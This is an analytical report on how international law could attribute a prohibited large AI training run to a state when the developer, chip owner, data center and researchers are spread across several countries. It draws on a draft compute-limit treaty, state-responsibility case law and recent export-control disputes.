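# Attributing a prohibited AI training run to a state when firm, compute and staff are dispersed

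## What would have to be attributed, and why dispersal makes it hard

In international law, attribution means treating the conduct of people or companies as the conduct of a state. It matters for artificial intelligence because treaties bind states, while private companies train most large AI models. If states ban AI training above some size and inspectors find a run that breaks the ban, the parties will want to know which government is responsible. This is hard to establish because a developer may own no chips, rent them through a subsidiary and employ people in several countries, all for ordinary commercial reasons.

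In the running example, which is invented, a developer trains a model for 30 days on 2,000 H100-equivalents (computing capacity equal to 2,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips) at 40% utilization, meaning that the chips do useful work at 40% of their peak speed. The run takes about 2 × 10^24 arithmetic operations, and an international agreement bans anything above 10^24. The developer's ultimate parent, the company at the top of its chain of ownership, is headquartered in the home state. Another company, from the owner state, owns the chips. The data center is in the host state, and the researchers log in from the staff state. The subsidiary that signed the cloud contract is registered in a fifth country. All five states have joined the agreement, and as far as anyone knows, no government ordered the run.

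### How the size of a run is counted

A training run is the computing job that produces a model. Chips feed data through the model, measure its errors and adjust billions of internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce those errors. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defines the term broadly as any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters, from the first training on a large dataset to later fine-tuning.

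The usual measure of size is the total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP: the individual additions and multiplications that the chips perform. For the running case the sum is

2,000 chips × 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second × 0.40 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 2.05 × 10^24 FLOP.

The figure of 989 trillion operations per second is the H100's peak rate in 16-bit arithmetic, according to the MIRI draft. Utilization is the least certain number in the calculation. At a little under 20% utilization, the same chips could run for the same month and stay below 10^24 operations. The total also depends on the number format, because Scher and colleagues count either the 16-bit equivalent or the total operations in the format the developer used, whichever is higher. An H100 works about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, so an 8-bit run at the same utilization would count as roughly 4 × 10^24 operations.

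Developers in Europe already face this kind of calculation, though for regulatory duties rather than a ban. The annex to the European Commission's guidelines (2025) offers a hardware-based method and an architecture-based one. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* describes the first as tracking processor use and the second as calculating the operations performed in training. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. By that rule, training a model with 70 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens takes about 2.1 × 10^24 operations, close to the figure in the running case.

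The two methods use different records. The data center operator and the chip owner know how many chips ran and for how long, while the developer and its researchers know the parameters and the dataset. In the running case, investigators therefore need records from more than one country just to confirm the size of the run by both methods.

They also need to agree on what to count. According to PPC Land, the Commission includes the computing used to generate synthetic data, which is training material produced by an AI. Scher and colleagues' definition seems to exclude it, since generating text does not change the parameters of the model being trained. If the developer in the running case spent half its month generating synthetic data, the rest of its computing would come to barely more than 10^24.

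The run is modest by the industry's standards. Scher and colleagues put the training compute of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, at 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and they count 50 to 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025.

### The draft ban and the word "jurisdiction"

No ban of this kind is in force. Scher and colleagues write that the political will for their agreement does not exist yet, and the diplomacy of late 2026 has not changed that. At their summit on September 25, Presidents Trump and Xi promised to continue an "AI dialogue" and to discuss a way of notifying each other of incidents, but they agreed to nothing binding (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). China is not opposed to oversight within a United Nations framework, while the United States sees no need for global controls, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). OpenAI's chief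 scientist has proposed that developers agree on common capability limits. Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, welcomes the idea but expects limits to fail unless they become a global agreement.

The MIRI text is therefore only an example of what a ban might look like, though an unusually complete one. Its Article IV prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP. The limit is 10^23 for post-training (further training of an existing model) and for any training of a model that predates the agreement. Above 10^22, a party must report the run before it starts, and inspectors from the United States and China must approve it in writing at the facility. In the running case, the developer passes 10^22 in about three and a half hours, 10^23 in a day and a half, and 10^24 halfway through the month.

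Article IV then prohibits each party from conducting such runs itself and from permitting "any entity within its jurisdiction" to conduct them. The draft defines twenty terms, including "AI chips" and "training run", but not "entity" or "jurisdiction". *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion text for general readers from If Anyone Builds It, uses the same phrase and also leaves both terms undefined. It acknowledges that its writers are not well versed in international law and that they expect specialists to redraft the treaty.

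In ordinary legal use, jurisdiction is a state's authority to make and enforce rules. A state can have it because something happens on its territory, because a company is registered there, or because a person is its national. These grounds overlap, and under this meaning each of the five states could fit the phrase. The table applies the wording to the running case by inference, since Scher and colleagues do not work through a dispersed training run.

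| State | Whom it can regulate | Why the phrase might reach it | What it could reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home state | The ultimate parent | The parent controls the project and its budget | A foreign subsidiary hired the chips |
| Owner state | The company that owns the chips | Its property did the arithmetic | A lessor does not "conduct" its customer's run |
| Host state | The data center and its operator | The computing took place there | The operator supplied a service and could not see the work |
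| Staff state | The researchers | They wrote the code and started the job | Employees are not an "entity", and no chip there did any training |
| Subsidiary's state | The company that signed the contract | It is the customer on paper | The company has no chips or researchers there to inspect |

Some of the replies are reasonable. One could argue that only the party that decides on a run and pays for it "conducts" it, and everyone else is a supplier. Under this reading, the owner state, and perhaps the host state, would not have conducted the run.

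Other articles support a wider reading. Article I obliges each party to prevent the development of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) "within their borders and jurisdictions", and the word "jurisdictions" would be redundant if it meant only territory. Under Article II, any unauthorized development above the training limits counts as an attempt at superintelligence. These clauses make it hard for the host state to argue that it had no duty to prevent a run on its own soil.

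Article VIII, which restricts AI research, comes closest to addressing the problem. It forbids the parties to assist prohibited research, including by funding it, hosting it or providing chips. Scher and colleagues explain in their notes that a company in one jurisdiction might hire an employee in a second, who operates chips in a third, and that each state should still have to prevent the part in its jurisdiction. This is close to the running case. But a developer can break the training limit without doing research, by applying a known method at a forbidden scale, and Article IV has no matching list of forbidden assistance. The omission seems more likely to be an oversight than a choice, because the commentary gives no reason for treating training more leniently than research. A lawyer for the owner state would still argue that it was deliberate, since the drafters covered suppliers in Article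 VIII. Negotiators could close the gap with one more paragraph.

The duty to stop a run has a similar flaw. A party that discovers a run above the limits must report and halt it, but only the host state can send officials into the building to cut the power. If the staff state finds out first, it can order the researchers to stop, but it cannot ensure that the run stops.

This kind of dispersal need not be a sign of bad faith, and the draft might even make it more common. Scher and colleagues want owners of small clusters to move their chips into larger, monitored data centers where necessary and use them remotely. They point out that remote use is already common in cloud computing.

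### Who ran it, whose act it was, and who failed to prevent it

Once inspectors have found the run, "who is responsible?" can mean three things, and the evidence for each is different.

Factual attribution establishes which people and companies carried out the run, including who decided to start it, who wrote the code, who paid, and who knew how large it would be. Investigators answer these questions with contracts, logs and testimony, and a complete answer may not involve a government.

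Legal attribution means treating the conduct as the act of a state. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the general rules in its *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). Article 1 makes a state responsible for every internationally wrongful act it commits. Article 2, in the UN General Assembly's 2001 text, requires that the action or omission be attributable to the state and breach one of the state's international obligations. A private company's conduct is not normally attributable to a state, but it can be on special grounds, for instance where the state directed or controlled the company. If the developer turned out to be a front for the home state's defense ministry, the home state would have conducted the run itself.

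Failure to prevent is a separate wrong. The state had no part in the run but did not keep its promise about private runs. Article 2 covers this case because it includes an "omission" as well as an action. The state answers for the inaction of its own officials, so nobody has to show that the developer acted on its behalf. In the MIRI draft, the relevant promise is not to "permit" runs. That wording leaves open whether a party must guarantee that no such run happens or only take reasonable steps, the standard lawyers call due diligence.

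Answering one of these questions can leave the others open. Inspectors might prove that the developer carried out the run and still find no government behind it. They might also find that no government had been careless, if the subsidiary had deceived the cloud provider and every regulator had done its job. Conversely, a host state that never required its data centers to report large jobs would be at fault even if nobody could work out which customer had used the chips.

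The 2026 paper *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* makes a similar separation for cyber operations that AI systems carry out. It distinguishes which state's system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment, and it does not treat a finding at one level as proof at another. It also cites the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an expert handbook on international law in cyberspace, for the view that an operation's origin in government infrastructure is usually insufficient evidence against that government. By analogy, a run in a state-owned data center would give investigators little more than a reason to question the host state. The analogy is loose, though, because the paper's framework begins with a state's system and the running case begins with a private one.

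*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that human rights law already obliges states to guard against AI that threatens life, whether public or private enterprises control its design. If so, a state could be at fault for failing to prevent a dangerous run even if no treaty prohibits it. This approach requires a standard for how much evidence of an existential threat triggers the duty, which is harder to apply than a FLOP threshold. Dispersal would also remain a problem, because human rights treaties commonly have their own jurisdiction clauses.

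Research on verification has so far dealt with attribution only in passing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats well-resourced states as the main threat and leaves enforcement aside. If the suspect is a government from the start, the question of who is responsible for a violation hardly comes up. Baker, Kulp and colleagues name attribution as an open challenge in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). They ask whether the cloud provider or its customer is to blame for a violation, and whether a government is behind a company's violation.

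Their tentative answer is to give cloud providers and host governments a duty to report violations. A provider or government is likely to notice a violation on its own machines or territory sooner than an international verifier, the body that checks compliance. Suspicion then falls on the party it reports, or on the provider or government itself if it stays silent.

This works best with one provider in one country. Silence is weak evidence of complicity, because a provider may not have known what its customer was doing, and with five states involved, each may assume that another will report. The running case is also small for the methods that Baker and colleagues have in mind, which deal with thousands of chips working for several months. A provider acting in good faith might not notice 2,000 chips working for one month.

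### Remedies, sanctions and trust

The dispute procedure in the MIRI draft begins when a party notifies the particular state it suspects. That state has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain. If that does not settle the matter, the complaining party can turn to the Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China. The council may require extra monitoring or the surrender of hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions". In the running case, the complaining state could notify any of five states. If it notifies the host state, it may learn five days later that a foreign customer ran the job. By then a sixth of the run's length has passed, and it has to start the complaint again with another state.

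The right remedy depends on what the state did. If the home state directed the run, the other parties can fairly demand that it stop the run and destroy the model. If the host state merely lacked a reporting rule, they can demand that it adopt one. Surrendering hardware would burden the owner state and the host state but leave the trained model untouched. The model is a set of files, which the developer may have copied to another country by then.

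Under general international law, a state responsible for a wrongful act must end it and make reparation. Injured states may take countermeasures, meaning steps that would otherwise be unlawful, but only against the responsible state, so a government that misattributes the run and targets the wrong state breaks the law itself.

Article XII of the draft allows protective actions against "a State or other actor" on credible evidence of prohibited activity, so nobody has to establish first that a state was behind the run. These actions are a last resort and range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware. In the running case, a strike would land on the host state's territory even if the developer had deceived that state too. The Executive Council reviews whether an action was necessary, proportionate and properly targeted, but only after a party has taken it.

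The larger risk may be to trust between the United States and China, because the agreement depends on each being satisfied that the other complies. If the developer's ultimate parent is American or Chinese and the rival government mistakes a private run for a covert state project, that government may resume its own training in response. Baker and colleagues list reciprocal non-compliance among the possible responses. If the rival government instead accepts that no state is to blame, other developers can copy the arrangement by placing the parent, chips and staff in different countries. The council cannot easily settle such a dispute, because its decisions require consensus and the accused home state would have one of the two votes.

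## The view that only a state that directed the run answers for it

Under the ordinary rule, a private company's conduct is not a state's own. Whether a state conducted the prohibited run in the running example therefore depends on whether a government ordered, directed or controlled the training. If none did, no state conducted the run, however many countries the developer, chips and researchers connect it to.

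International law does not treat everything that a country's citizens, residents and companies do as the act of their state, though in theory a legal system could. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) explains that this limits responsibility to what a state does as an organization and respects the autonomy of people who act on their own account. The principle is at least a century old. In 1923, assassins on Greek soil killed the chairman and several members of an international commission marking out the border with Albania. Jurists advised the League of Nations that a state is responsible for such a crime only if it neglected reasonable measures to prevent it or to pursue the criminals.

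The case for keeping this rule in an AI agreement is strong, and dispersal makes it stronger. If registration, ownership or nationality were enough, all five states in the running case would be treated as having carried out the run, including governments that had never heard of the developer. The complaining state could then take countermeasures against any of them. A host government that discovered and reported a prohibited run would be admitting its own violation, which would give it a reason to keep quiet. Attribution on these grounds would also make it harder to distinguish a rival's secret program from a company's breach.

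The parties could agree on a stricter rule, because a specific undertaking or guarantee overrides the Commission's rules. A treaty could make each state answer for every run by a company headquartered there. Governments would probably hesitate to sign it, since they would be guaranteeing the behavior of companies they cannot fully supervise.

### When conduct counts as the state's own

Under Article 2, other states have to show attribution and breach, but not damage or bad intentions unless the treaty says so. A ministry that trained the model itself could therefore not defend the run by saying it had expected lower utilization and meant to stay under 10^24 operations.

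Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ is the state's conduct. Organs include ministries, courts, and provincial and local authorities, and the rule covers their commercial activities too. A government cannot avoid the rule by denying official status to a body that in fact acts as its organ. Article 7 extends the rule to officials who exceed their powers. In the Caire case, which the International Law Commission cites, two Mexican officers shot a French national after failing to extort money from him. Mexico was responsible because the officers had acted under cover of their rank and used the means that came with it. By analogy, if staff at a military laboratory disobeyed orders and used its computers for a prohibited run, the run would still be the state's act.

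Article 5 covers bodies outside the government to which the law gives public powers. They can be private companies, such as security firms that guard prisons under contract, but the state answers for them only while they use those powers. If a railway company has its own police, the state answers for their arrests but not for the company's ticket sales. A company that licenses large computing jobs under a statute would likewise act for the state when it refused a license, but not when it trained a model.

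A statute that required a company to build a national model would be harder to classify. The Commission does not define governmental authority precisely, but looks at the content of the powers, how and why the state conferred them, and how far the company is accountable to the government for using them. Since private firms train large models for ordinary commercial reasons, training alone is probably not an exercise of governmental authority.

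Article 11 covers a state that adopts private conduct afterwards. After militants seized the United States embassy in Tehran in 1979, the International Court of Justice did not treat the seizure itself as Iran's act, because it had too little evidence that an Iranian authority had ordered it. The court did attribute the occupation to Iran once Ayatollah Khomeini and other authorities had endorsed it and decided to continue it. According to the International Law Commission, approval is generally not enough, and the state must accept the conduct as its own.

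A home government that congratulated the developer on its new model would therefore not have adopted the run. It might adopt the run by taking over the project on day 20, when the run had passed 10^24 operations, and ordering the staff to finish. The order would make the last ten days of the run the state's act, and Article 11 could cover the earlier part. The Commission sees good reason to backdate a clear and unqualified adoption.

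Article 8 is the most important provision when the developer is private. It attributes conduct to the state if a person or group acts on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control. Any one of these is enough, but it must relate to the conduct that broke the obligation. The idea of instructions is fairly simple, but international courts have disagreed about control.

### How much control is enough

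The dispute goes back to *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in *Military and Paramilitary Activities*. The court had to decide whether the United States was responsible for killings and kidnappings by the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. The US authorities had largely financed, trained, equipped, armed and organized the FDN, the main contra force, and Congress had allowed up to $24 million for the 1984 fiscal year. Nicaragua argued that every offensive had followed a new infusion of funds, so Washington must have decided the timing. The judges accepted that an offensive might have to wait for money, but they did not infer that each payment was intended to trigger one.

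The judges first asked whether the contras were so dependent on the United States, and so fully under its control, that they should be treated as one of its organs. The evidence was too thin to show this, and the rebels had kept fighting after the authorization for military aid ended in October 1984. The judges then asked whether the United States had "effective control" of the particular operations in which the alleged abuses took place. They found that even a decisive part in financing the force, choosing its targets and planning its operations was not enough, because the rebels could have committed the abuses without American control. The United States was responsible for its own conduct toward Nicaragua, including its support for the contras, but not for everything the contras did.

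In 1999 the ICTY, the United Nations tribunal for crimes committed in the former Yugoslavia, rejected this standard for organized groups. Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, was on trial for crimes against non-Serb civilians. The International Crimes Database's *The Prosecutor v. Duško Tadić* describes the takeover of Prijedor and the attack on the town of Kozarac in 1992, followed by the detention of non-Serb civilians. The tribunal tried individuals, not states, but some of the charges applied only in an international war, so it had to decide whether the Bosnian Serb army was fighting on behalf of the neighboring Federal Republic of Yugoslavia.

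The ICTY's appeal judges did not require proof of specific orders when a state controls a group with a chain of command, whose members normally do what its leaders decide. They required only "overall control", meaning that the state finances or equips the group and also helps to coordinate or plan its general activity. For individuals and unorganized groups, they still required specific instructions or later public approval. Yugoslavia had paid the salaries of Bosnian Serb officers, transferred its own officers to their units and directed their operations. The judges concluded that Yugoslavia had overall control and that the war was international.

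The International Court of Justice took up the question again in the *Bosnian Genocide* case (2007). Bosnia and Herzegovina argued that Serbia was responsible for genocide, including the killing of more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica in 1995. The court found that Bosnian Serb forces had committed genocide at Srebrenica. It did not attribute the genocide to Serbia, because these forces were not completely dependent on Serbia and had not carried out the massacre on its instructions or under its effective control.

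The judges declined to follow *Tadić*. They reasoned that the tribunal had not needed to settle a general question of state responsibility to try an individual, and that the overall control test would make states responsible for too much that their own organs had not decided. They therefore found that Serbia had not committed genocide itself, but had violated its separate obligation to prevent genocide at Srebrenica.

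For a dispute between states over an AI agreement, effective control is the better guide to the law. The court that hears such disputes has endorsed it twice, the second time after considering the tribunal's criticism. The International Law Commission also requires the state to have directed or controlled the specific operation, although it leaves the degree of control to be judged case by case. Experts still disagree about how to apply the rules to new technology. GCSP's *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (2025), by a group of European and Chinese specialists, records differing views on how these standards apply in cyberspace, where proxies and anonymity are common.

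### Three versions of the running case

The judgments on control concerned armed groups, so applying them to an AI developer requires inference. Some recent writing on AI and state responsibility takes a different approach. International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) discusses how opaque machine-learning systems make it harder to trace a harmful cyber operation to human intentions. A training run is easier to trace, because people choose the chips, the data and the starting date. A note on Verfassungsblog (2024) argues that the existing rules can still cover violations by AI systems. *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* is more relevant to training runs, since it covers the development stage and responsibility connected with private actors, but its subject is military technology.

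Suppose first that the developer is an ordinary private firm, financed by investors, and that its home government has no say in what it trains. Under either test, the run is not an act of any state. A tax break or a building permit for the data center does not change this, because a state that permits an activity has not taken charge of it.

The answer could change if the subsidiary that signed the cloud contract were a shell that a ministry set up to hide its own project. International law generally treats companies as separate entities, but the International Law Commission notes an exception where the corporate form is a mere device for fraud or evasion. That exception would not cover a subsidiary that exists for tax reasons.

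The second version is a national champion, a company that the home state supports as its leading developer. In this example, a state fund owns 60% of the parent, public grants pay for half of the chip rental and the ministry of technology chose the chief executive. On this view, that support is not enough to attribute the run to the state, though the run looks like a state project and a rival government might well treat it as one. The contras arguably depended more on the United States, and their dependence was not enough to attribute their acts to it.

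Cases about state-owned companies lead to the same result. When Iran's state-owned oil company seized property, the tribunal that heard American claims against Iran did not attribute the seizure to the state, because nobody had proved that Iran used its ownership to direct it. The tribunal did attribute companies' conduct to the state in other cases, where there was evidence that the state had used its ownership or control to achieve a particular result. The International Law Commission relies on these decisions to distinguish owning or controlling a company from using that position to direct particular conduct. Shares give a government the power to direct a company, and grants give it funding to withhold, but neither proves that it used this influence to bring about the run. Requiring proof of direction also avoids having to decide what percentage of ownership makes a state the author of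 a run, when one state fund might own shares in the developer, the chip owner and the data center at once.

The looser test of overall control could produce a different answer for the champion, but it is unclear whether that test applies to companies. The ICTY confines it to military groups in some passages, but in another refers to "any other hierarchically organised group", which could describe a firm with managers and departments. The narrower reading seems safer, because the precedents the judges relied on mostly involved armed forces or armed groups. The judges also wanted more compelling evidence when the group operates outside the controlling state's territory. By analogy, that would make it harder to attribute a run in the host state to the home state.

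The table shows how further findings about the champion might change the result. It assumes that overall control can apply to companies.

| What investigators find | Effective control | Overall control |
|---|---|---|
| The ministry could have ended the grants at any time | No | No |
| Officials help to write the company's yearly training plan, but managers decide on each run | Probably not | Probably |
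| The ministry chose the chips, dates and size of this run | Yes | Yes |
| The state fund used its votes to force the run through against the managers' wishes | Yes | Yes |
| Officials approved the run, but only as a safety regulator | No | No |

The regulator's approval would still breach the home state's promise not to permit such runs, even though the company conducted the run.

In the third version, the home government gives the developer a written order for the run. The argument about control then hardly matters, because instructions are a separate ground in Article 8 and nobody has to show that officials supervised the work. *Nicaragua* offers a precedent. As the ICTY recounts, the United States was held responsible for the mining of Nicaraguan ports by Latin American operatives, whom its personnel had paid, instructed and supervised. An order would also make the run the home state's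 act even if the chips, the building and the researchers were all abroad.

Much could still depend on the wording of the order. Suppose the ministry had ordered a model trained with 5 × 10^23 operations and the developer used four times as many. A state that gives lawful instructions does not generally take on the risk that someone will carry them out unlawfully. The International Law Commission's test is whether the excess was incidental to the task or clearly went beyond it, and a fourfold excess seems clearly beyond it.

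An order to train on 2,000 H100s for 30 days, with no figure for total operations, is a closer case. The ministry could argue that the run would have stayed within the limit at a low enough utilization. This defense is weak because a competent developer would probably achieve higher utilization, so the order made a breach likely. If the ministry also had effective control of the work, it would answer for the run even if the developer had ignored a particular instruction.

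### When no government directed the run

The main objection to this view is that it seems to leave no state responsible for a purely private run, the most likely kind of violation. A government could watch a developer pass 10^24 operations, do nothing and truthfully say that it had not conducted the run.

A defender of the view can reply that the government would then answer for doing nothing. Iran was responsible for failing to protect the American embassy even before it adopted the occupation as its own, and Serbia was responsible for failing to prevent a genocide it had not committed. The MIRI draft's promise not to permit prohibited runs creates a similar duty. The objection therefore defeats only the most literal form of the view, in which a state that did not direct the run answers for nothing connected with it.

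But responsibility for failing to prevent a violation may have milder consequences. In the *Bosnian Genocide* case, the International Court of Justice did not order Serbia to pay compensation for failing to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, because Bosnia had not shown that Serbia would have averted it by doing its duty. The court treated its finding against Serbia as sufficient satisfaction for that failure. A government that quietly welcomes a prohibited run therefore has a reason not to order it. If the government keeps paying the grants and leaves the company to guess its wishes, it answers at most for poor supervision.

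The ICTY argued for a looser test to prevent this kind of evasion. The parties to an AI agreement could adopt its approach by treating a run as a state's own if the government both funds the developer and helps to plan its training. This would not affect ordinary private firms, but a government that funds a national champion would know in advance that joining the company's planning meetings makes it answerable for the company's runs.

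## The view that the state hosting the data center answers

If no government directed the run, the most obvious government to blame is the one that could have stopped it. In this report's running example, that is usually the host state. A developer can change its contracts and subsidiaries in a day, but 2,000 chips need a building, cooling and around three megawatts of electricity for a month. The host can require the operator to register the cluster, and it can inspect the site and cut off the power. The run passes 10^24 operations on day 15, so a host that learns of it in the first two weeks can prevent the violation.

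Other governments cannot simply enter the host's territory to collect evidence themselves. In November 1946 the British navy swept mines from Albanian waters against Albania's wishes, partly to secure them as evidence. The International Court of Justice held in *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* that the sweep violated Albanian sovereignty, even though Albania had failed in its own duties. Unless an AI agreement gives inspectors a right of entry, the other parties depend on the host for access.

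On this view the host answers for its own failure to prevent the run, not for the training itself.

### What the host knew

The usual legal standard for such a failure is due diligence, the duty to take reasonable steps, which a state can meet even if the steps fail. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace*, from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, gives the example of the Commission's 2001 articles on hazardous activities. The articles require states to take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant cross-border harm or at least minimize the risk of it, but not to guarantee that harm will never occur.

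Lawyers have not settled how far the duty extends. The International Law Commission took up the subject only in 2025, according to its *Due diligence in international law* (2025). Penelope Ridings, who leads that work, addressed the main uncertainty in a lecture for the LCIL International Law Centre Podcast, which is whether states have a general duty not to harm one another's rights or whether due diligence only describes how carefully they must carry out some other obligation. The answer matters little for parties to a training ban, because the ban supplies the other obligation, but it matters more for a host that never joined.

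A host cannot stop a run it does not know about, so its responsibility depends largely on proof that it knew. Three weeks before the 1946 minesweeping, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters and 45 men died. Nobody established who had laid the mines, but Britain argued that Albania must have known about them in any case.

The International Court of Justice (1949) refused to infer knowledge merely from Albania's control of its waters, and held that this control did not shift the burden of proof. The control did allow other states to ask Albania for an explanation, and Albania could not answer simply that it knew nothing. Because a state's exclusive control of its territory often keeps the victim from getting direct proof, Britain could also rely on circumstantial evidence, as long as the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt.

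Two sets of facts persuaded the court. First, the Albanian authorities had watched the channel closely and even fired at ships. After the mines came to light, they protested against the British sweep but not the minelaying, and they opened no investigation. Second, the minelaying had been easy to see. It took at least two hours, and the nearest mine lay 500 meters from the shore. When the court's experts sent a blacked-out boat past a lookout post on a moonless night, observers on shore saw and heard it.

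The court concluded that Albania had known about the mines. Its coastguards had reported the British ships almost two hours before the first explosion, which left enough time to warn them, but nobody did. Albania therefore owed compensation even though no one had shown that it laid the mines. By analogy, a host that knew on day 10 that a run was under way could hardly escape compensation as Serbia did in the *Bosnian Genocide* case, since it could have stopped the run by cutting the power. The complaining state would still have to show what damage the run had done to it.

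By the same reasoning, the data center's location alone would not prove that the host state in the running case knew about the training. Three megawatts is a small load for a large data center, and electricity use does not show whether the computing is training or something else. A ministry's registration of the cluster would be better evidence, as would a warning from the operator that officials ignored. A host that protested against an inspection but never investigated the developer would also look suspicious.

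Albania's vigilance helped prove its knowledge. If states were responsible only for what they actually knew, they would have an incentive not to monitor their data centers, because a government that never looks leaves less evidence of its knowledge than one that keeps careful records. A due diligence standard reduces this incentive because it also covers what a state should have known.

### What reasonable supervision involves

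The best guide to how closely a host state must supervise a data center is the International Court of Justice's judgment in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010). Uruguay had authorized two pulp mills on the river that forms its border with Argentina. One, Orion, belonged to the Finnish company Botnia, so the dispute concerned a government's supervision of a foreign firm's plant.

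The judges held that Uruguay had to adopt suitable rules, enforce them with some vigilance, and monitor public and private operators. It also had to assess the likely effects of a mill before authorizing it and continue monitoring once the mill was running.

Uruguay met the standard on pollution. The International Court of Justice found "no conclusive evidence" of a lack of due diligence (Cariboni, 2010, *World Court Highlights Environmental Vulnerability of Uruguay River*). But it also found that Uruguay had breached its duty to cooperate with Argentina and the two countries' river commission while the mills were still being planned. The two findings are related because the court linked notifying other states of new projects to due diligence (McIntyre, *The World Court's Ongoing Contribution to International Water Law*).

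These duties rested partly on a treaty about the river, so they would not automatically apply to AI. The comparison does suggest that a host would have to keep checking a data center after approving it. How often it should check depends on how quickly a run can break the limit. One surprise inspection a year would have about an 8% chance of falling within the 30-day run in this report's example. An inspection every 30 days would always fall within the run, but about half the time the run would already have passed 10^24 operations. Weekly inspections would give the host at least two chances to stop the run in time, if inspectors could recognize it. Requiring operators to report large jobs before they start would cost most governments less.

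The standard also varies with the risk and with the state's means. *From Compute to Coercion*, a paper on cloud infrastructure and state responsibility, proposes regulating cloud providers according to the severity and likelihood of harm and the providers' knowledge, control over the infrastructure and reasonably available means. The Commission's commentary on hazardous activities similarly calls for more care where the possible harm is greater. It allows for a state's economic level, but still calls for a minimum level of vigilance from every government.

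The parties to a training ban would probably disagree about the risk, but they judged it when they agreed on the limit. A host that thought the limit too low should have said so in the negotiations, rather than argue afterward that a run of 2 × 10^24 operations is ordinary by the industry's standards and deserved only ordinary attention.

### Three hosts

Suppose first that the host never asked who was using the cluster, had no register of large clusters and no reporting rule, and learned of the run from foreign inspectors. This is the clearest case of a failure of due diligence, because the host could have found out with little effort. It might have an excuse if the agreement had come into force only weeks before, or if the operator had hidden the chips.

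A host that asked and was deceived is in a much better position. Suppose the subsidiary declared a run at 19% utilization, or about 9.7 × 10^23 operations, just under the limit. If the declaration was plausible and the host checked it against the operator's records, the host has probably done its duty, even if the records were false. Its case is weaker if it filed the declaration and never looked again, because a careful regulator would have wanted to see the actual figures after a week for a run declared so close to the limit. Once the host discovers the deception, it has to stop the run and report it.

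The third host knew about the run, and its duty to act began when it found out. On day 10 it could have kept the run below the limit, but by day 28 the run had already broken the ban, and the host could only have halted it, preserved the evidence and told the other parties. A host that did neither would be responsible for a serious omission, but its knowledge alone would not make the run its own act.

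### The American warning about tolerating evasion

The United States already threatens consequences for governments that let companies misuse their territory. It does so in the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a November export rule that aims mainly to stop Chinese companies from using American chips in foreign data centers. The Commerce Department will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. For those countries, it will consider restricting imports, requiring new licenses for advanced chips, or downgrading their status in the US export control system. It may also blacklist the foreign companies and people involved, or temporarily ban exports to them.

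None of this requires Washington to attribute a company's conduct to its host government. The evasion remains the company's act, and the government faces consequences for tolerating it. Washington also does not have to prove a breach of an international obligation before it blocks chip sales, since states are generally free to restrict their exports. Import restrictions could be harder to justify under trade agreements.

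The warning is a useful model for the host view, but it lacks the safeguards that a treaty could provide. One government writes the rule, judges whether another has tolerated evasion and chooses the penalty. The rule also requires a license for chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, however carefully each government supervises its data centers, because the bureau considers the risk of diversion there too high. In late November Nvidia went further and halted chip shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries, as Antara News' *US ready to build secure AI export framework with Indonesia* (2026) reports. A host that loses its supply whatever it does has less reason to pay for inspections, so an AI agreement would do better to tie penalties to the host's own conduct.

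### How Southeast Asian governments have responded

Malaysia has accepted much of the task but lacks the information to carry it out. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on November 18 that data center operators should comply with the American rule, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The government has since ordered operators across 117 approved data center projects not to host, or lease capacity to, seven companies that Washington had blacklisted. But The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that the minister told parliament on December 1 that the authorities did not know who was importing Nvidia's chips and had asked the United States for a list. Under a training ban, a host without records of who imported its chips would struggle to show that it had supervised its clusters,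 though it could fairly reply that foreign sellers and governments had the records it needed.

Malaysia has also set a political limit on which American conditions it will accept. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim would accept a condition that US companies export the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States. He rejected any condition that would prevent Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026).

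Singapore will help with checks but does not enforce other countries' export controls. *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Lawrence Wong promised firm action against businesses that use Singapore to get around those controls. American officials had carried out an on-site check at Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore, in June 2025. Tham also reports that Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue from chip sales in 2025 but only 1% of the chips were in use there, which is a reason for caution about sales figures.

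Singapore's investigation of Megaspeed focuses on whether the company broke Singaporean law, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). Police powers are normally limited in this way, so if a host state signs an AI agreement but never makes prohibited runs illegal at home, its police may have nothing to investigate. Due diligence would probably require the host to pass such a law first.

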